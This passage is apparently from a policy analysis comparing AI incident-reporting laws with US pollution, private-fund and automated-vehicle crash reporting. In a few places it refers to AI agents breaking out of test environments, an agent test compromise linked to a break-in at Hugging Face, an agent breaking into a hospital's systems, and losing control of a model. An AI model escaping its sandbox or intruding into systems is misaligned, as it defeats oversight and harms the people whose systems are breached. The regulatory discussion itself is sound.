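Filings could also weaken the case for licensing. In the invented case, the power to block is worth 5.7 per model to a government with perfect information. If several years of filings and tests showed that one model in a hundred was dangerous instead of one in ten, that power would be worth only 0.57, before subtracting the cost of running a licensing office and the losses from delaying all the safe models. Someone who is confident that frontier models are mostly harmless therefore has a reason to want that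 record. But Reason Foundation warns that if companies file routine summaries that nobody analyses, legislators may decide that transparency has failed and turn to stricter regulation.

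## What has compulsory reporting achieved in other fields without prior approval?

McKernon and colleagues support their AI registry by pointing to registers of drugs, chemicals, nuclear devices and dangerous pathogens. Their own descriptions show that most of these are poor tests of registration alone. The US Food and Drug Administration uses its registers to support its approval of products before sale. European law requires special authorisation for the most worrying chemicals, and American inspectors check what organisations that handle dangerous pathogens have disclosed. If one of these systems prevents harm, the reason may be the approval or inspection rather than the register.

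Three other American regimes are better tests because companies must report to an office whose approval they don't need. Factories publish how much toxic material they release, managers of hedge funds and other private funds file confidential reports, and makers of automated cars report crashes.

### Factories that publish their pollution

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed the law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants above a threshold must report their releases of each listed chemical every year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the figures in a public database. The inventory doesn't limit releases, so a plant that doubles its emissions still complies with this law as long as it reports the new figure.

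The EPA released an early set of figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined whether journalists and investors learned anything from them. Newspapers were more likely to write about a company if it had reported more pollution. On the day of the release, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, relative to what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. That is a small loss for a large company, but the factories were polluting no more than the day before, so investors were presumably reacting to the information.

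Later research suggests that publicity works unevenly. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012), which covers 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009, starts from a model in which companies cut emissions because they fear press coverage. It finds that a plant's emissions get more coverage when more newspapers are nearby. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) finds that investors' reactions differ among three highly polluting industries. Earlier studies had found no effect on households, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that people changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory expanded. House prices also fell, but only within half a mile of the plants that reported the most.

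Reported releases fell by about 40 per cent between 1988 and 1999. The EPA and many others have attributed much of the decline to publication, but *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* points out that the existing research consisted mainly of studies of share prices. A fall in a company's share price gives its managers a reason to cut releases, but it doesn't show that they did.

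It is hard to establish how much of the fall was due to disclosure, because nobody had kept a national record of toxic emissions before the inventory. Releases fell by 40 per cent over eleven years, or about 4.5 per cent a year. If better equipment and other laws would have cut them by 1 per cent a year anyway, they would have fallen by about 10 per cent without disclosure, which could then explain up to 30 percentage points of the fall. At 3 per cent a year, they would have fallen by 28 per cent, and disclosure could explain only up to 12 points. Congress also tightened the law on toxic air pollution in 1990, in the middle of the period.

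Some of the reported fall may reflect changes in reporting rather than lower releases. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without any change in actual releases. Plants that drop below the reporting threshold also stop reporting. If ten plants each cut their releases of a chemical from 12 tons to 11, just enough to fall below the threshold, the database would show a fall from 120 tons to zero, although actual releases had only fallen to 110.

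Disclosure probably reduced pollution somewhat, since journalists and investors paid attention to it. But the 40 per cent figure is better read as an upper limit on disclosure's effect than as an estimate.

### Fund managers who report in confidence

Hedge funds and private equity funds invest money from institutions and wealthy people, and often borrow heavily to invest more. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators realised how little they knew about these funds. Luis Aguilar, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment markets regulator, said there was "no baseline of reliable information" for judging the risk they posed, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to collect data on these funds. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators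 that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

The SEC collects data on private funds through Form PF. A firm that manages funds, called an adviser, must file if its private funds hold more than $150 million. It reports which funds it manages and their size, performance and borrowing (Lofchie, *Treasury Department Researchers Analyze Form PF Data*). The SEC shares the filings in confidence with FSOC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (BCLP, *SEC and CFTC propose significant rollback of Form PF reporting requirements*). In the first round of filings, 2,305 advisers reported on 18,015 funds (WatersTechnology, *As SEC Grows Analytics, Form PF Data Quality Should Sharpen*).

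Officials have used the filings for research and supervision. Lofchie describes a study by the Treasury's Office of Financial Research that found that borrowing had increased among some companies that private equity funds control. The SEC can also use the data to decide which advisers to examine. But the data still had weaknesses after a decade. In 2022 an SEC commissioner argued that the form needed changes to improve the quality and consistency of advisers' reports (SEC's *Statement on Proposed Amendments to Form PF*). FSOC also appears to have relied most on some of the least accurate items.

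FSOC decisions that resulted from Form PF are harder to find. According to GAO (2023), the audit office of Congress, FSOC placed some companies other than banks under additional regulation between 2012 and 2014, but none was mainly a private fund business. FSOC had never used its power to designate a financial activity as important to the whole system, and its staff said it could deal with most risks through recommendations in its annual report or by other means. Those recommendations are not binding, so if FSOC sees dangerous borrowing at hedge funds, it usually has to persuade another regulator to act.

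Reports can also arrive too late to help in a crisis. In March 2020, hedge funds that had borrowed to trade US government bonds sold large amounts of them, and the bond market nearly stopped working. Large hedge fund advisers had 60 days after each quarter to file Form PF, so in mid-March officials had figures for 31 December, and the next set wasn't due until 30 May. The Federal Reserve had to start buying bonds on a huge scale long before then. Government economists later used the filings to study what the funds had done, so Form PF was more useful for explaining the crisis than for managing it. Earlier filings could still have shown borrowing that built up over several quarters. Since December 2023, large hedge fund advisers have had to report certain emergencies, such as very large losses, within 72 hours.

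In 2024 regulators decided to require more detail on Form PF, but they have postponed the new requirements three times, most recently to 1 October 2026 (Taft's *SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission Reverse Course on Form PF Amendments*). In *Delay to Dismantle*, Oscar Valdés Viera (2025) accused the SEC of gutting its own early warning system.

In April 2026 the regulators went further and proposed reducing reporting. The threshold at which large hedge fund advisers face the fullest requirements would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, according to the SEC's *Form PF Reporting* (2026). The threshold for filing at all would rise from $150 million to $1 billion. Almost half of the advisers would no longer have to file, but those still filing manage about 94 per cent of the assets, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC and CFTC Propose Scaling Back Form PF Requirements*.

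Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that earlier changes to the form had burdened advisers "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data" (Orrick (2026)). He favours lighter regulation in general, but his complaint is hard to dismiss. The form's supporters can cite research and better-planned examinations, but not a crisis that it helped to prevent. Outsiders can't easily judge its value because the filings are secret. They still know more about it than about the federal AI reports of 2024, because SEC staff publish an annual report on how they use the data. California's and New York's annual reports will help by summarising incidents, but the public will also need to know what officials did about them.

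### Car makers that report crashes

Automated driving is a closer comparison with AI because the product is largely software that changes often, and its maker is usually among the first to know when it fails. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before companies sell them. Companies certify that their own cars meet federal standards. NHTSA can investigate, and it can seek a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

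NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which aim to do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver pays attention. A company must report a crash if it was sufficiently serious and the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

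NHTSA didn't need new legislation to impose its reporting requirement, because an existing statute lets it require anyone to file reports or answer questions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations. By comparison, New York's fine for failing to register as an AI developer is $1,000 a day.

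In the first ten months, 25 companies reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems to NHTSA, according to its *Summary Report* (2022). Nobody was hurt in 108 of the crashes, and only one caused serious injuries. But NHTSA learned from one report that a prototype had crashed. The crash led to a recall of the prototype's software, and NHTSA then asked the company whether its repair was adequate.

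Later reports led to more investigations. Ford notified NHTSA of two crashes in which its Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on highways at night, and the agency opened an inquiry, according to Transport Topics' *Spate of Self-Driving Probes Points to Higher Safety Bar*. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* cites a Reuters report that by December 2024 NHTSA had used the data in investigations involving six companies. Tesla's reports increased scrutiny of Autopilot, and the company recalled more than 2 million cars. The reports were only part of the reason for that recall, because NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, just a few weeks after the order.

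Companies don't always report fully. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could prove the omission because there was video of the crash. An official who reads a developer's summary of its internal AI tests usually has nothing comparable to check it against.

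The crash data also have biases, which NHTSA describes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Some cars send their maker detailed data within minutes of a crash, while other makers hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and some confused driver-assistance systems with automated driving systems.

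Suppose one company's cars drive 100 million miles and it reports 40 crashes, having learned of 95 per cent of them. Another company's cars drive 5 million miles and it reports 5 crashes, having learned of only 20 per cent. The first company's cars have had about 42 crashes, or 0.42 per million miles, while the second's have had 25, or 5 per million miles. The first company's cars therefore crash about a twelfth as often per mile, even though it reported eight times as many crashes.

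Something like this may have happened to Tesla, which accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by late 2024, according to Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more data from them. AI developers that monitor their agents closely could have the same problem, because they will find more incidents to report than developers that do little monitoring.

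### What changed in 2025

President Trump's transition team recommended repealing the crash-reporting order, saying it collected too much data. NHTSA kept the order but loosened its requirements from June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one originally, and they report less serious ones monthly. Most minor crashes in which another vehicle hits an automated car are exempt if the damage is $1,000 or less. When several companies are involved in one crash, usually only one has to report it.

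Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no reportable crashes. This saves work, but it makes it harder for NHTSA to tell a company that has had no crashes from one that has stopped reporting. The federal AI rule proposed in 2024 would have let the government make that distinction for almost two years after a developer's last notice.

Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 car's crash if the only reason for reporting it is that the car was towed away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that NHTSA should have strengthened reporting instead. NHTSA defends the lighter rules in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), saying that after thousands of reports it has found minor collisions less likely to give it something to act on.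 It now plans to turn the reporting order, which expires after three years, into a permanent regulation. NHTSA kept the order under an administration that wanted less regulation, which is some evidence that its investigators find the reports useful.

NHTSA can still be slow to act on what it receives. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's defect investigators had improved how they assess risk but missed their own deadlines for all five types of investigation examined, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Department of Transportation Inspector General Audit of NHTSA Office of Defects Investigation*. A much smaller AI office could have the same problem.

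NHTSA's definitions may be more useful to AI regulators than its numbers. It defines a crash as any physical impact that allegedly causes damage, injury or death, and a company has notice of a crash once it hears an allegation from any source, even if it hasn't verified it. NHTSA made the definition broad and objective so that companies would make fewer judgement calls. An AI developer, by contrast, has to judge whether an event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

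If a similar AI rule had treated an unexplained compromise during an agent test as an alleged breach, OpenAI would have had to report the events of 5 July 2026 within five days, by the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

### Which of these the AI rules resemble

Reporting has worked differently in each of these fields. Factories' reports have an effect mainly through publicity, while the effect of fund advisers' reports depends on other authorities using their own powers. Car makers' reports lead to enforcement by the agency that receives them.

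| Regime | Who sees the reports | What is known to have followed | Closest AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Anyone | Press coverage, lower share prices and a fall of about 40 per cent in reported releases, partly for other reasons | Public frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York |
| Form PF | The SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and FSOC | Research and supervision, but no known use of FSOC's strongest powers on private funds | The federal reports of 2024; California's and New York's quarterly summaries on internal use |
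| Standing General Order | NHTSA, and the public with some details removed | Investigations, at least one recall and a penalty for incomplete reporting | The EU AI Act |

Publicity will probably work less well for AI than for pollution. A journalist can use the inventory to rank factories by tons of a named chemical, but can't rank AI developers in the same way because each chooses its own tests and describes the results in its own words. Bad news about pollution also rarely attracts customers, whereas investors and customers may take a report that a model is unusually good at hacking as a sign that its developer is ahead. Publicity would work better if developers had to publish comparable figures that no company would boast about, such as how often their agents break out of their test environments.

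California's and New York's confidential summaries on internal use most resemble Form PF. The emergency office and DIGIT can pass them on, but neither can order a developer to stop using a model, so the result depends on whether somebody else has suitable powers and is willing to use them. Bommasani and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that existing authorities could deal with many of the risks that incident reports reveal without new powers over AI, and that the reports would show where powers are missing. That could work when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, because laws and agencies already cover that. FSOC's experience suggests it would be harder for a risk that many agencies share but none is responsible for, such as a company losing control of a model.

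The European Commission is the closest to NHTSA because it can also investigate a product and have it taken off the market. Incident reporting in California and New York looks similar, but officials there can punish a developer for failing to report or for breaking its own published framework, not simply because its model is dangerous. By the earlier argument about the value of information, NHTSA's reports are more valuable because the agency can respond to them in more ways.

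American oversight of automated cars still involves some prior approval. California, where 90 of the first 130 reported crashes happened, requires permits for driverless cars. In July 2026 NHTSA also allowed Zoox to sell robotaxis that don't meet parts of eight federal safety standards, on the condition that the agency can issue operational authorisations as the technology matures (Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026)). The exemption relaxed a rule that would otherwise have kept Zoox's cars off the market, and the crash reports did not create that rule, so the case gives little support to the fear that AI registration will turn into licensing.

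### Where the comparison with AI fails

Thousands of plants and fund advisers file reports, but New York's AI register may list only about six companies. Officials can find patterns in 130 crashes, even when most are minor. But if each AI developer had a serious incident once every 50 years on average, six developers would together have one about every eight years. Several years without a report would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the risk was rising.

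She would learn more from frequent minor events, but the AI statutes mostly exclude those. NHTSA doesn't collect near misses either, and it rejected a request to start, citing the extra work for companies. But it receives reports of many crashes that hurt nobody, and its investigators can learn from those before somebody dies.

Reports on chemical releases and car crashes describe frequent events that have already happened. The AI laws mainly address catastrophes that may never have happened, such as a model helping someone to start an epidemic. Until one happens, officials have to rely on tests and forecasts, which are easier to dispute than a crash. Form PF is the best comparison for such rare events, because financial crises are also rare and costly. Its record is the least encouraging of the three, even though regulators can study earlier crises to learn which figures to watch.

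Finally, recalls are less useful for AI than for cars. Tesla could correct its software by sending an update to its customers' cars, but a developer cannot do the same for a model whose weights are public. NHTSA lets companies sell first and corrects defects later, an approach that depends on early failures being small enough to learn from.
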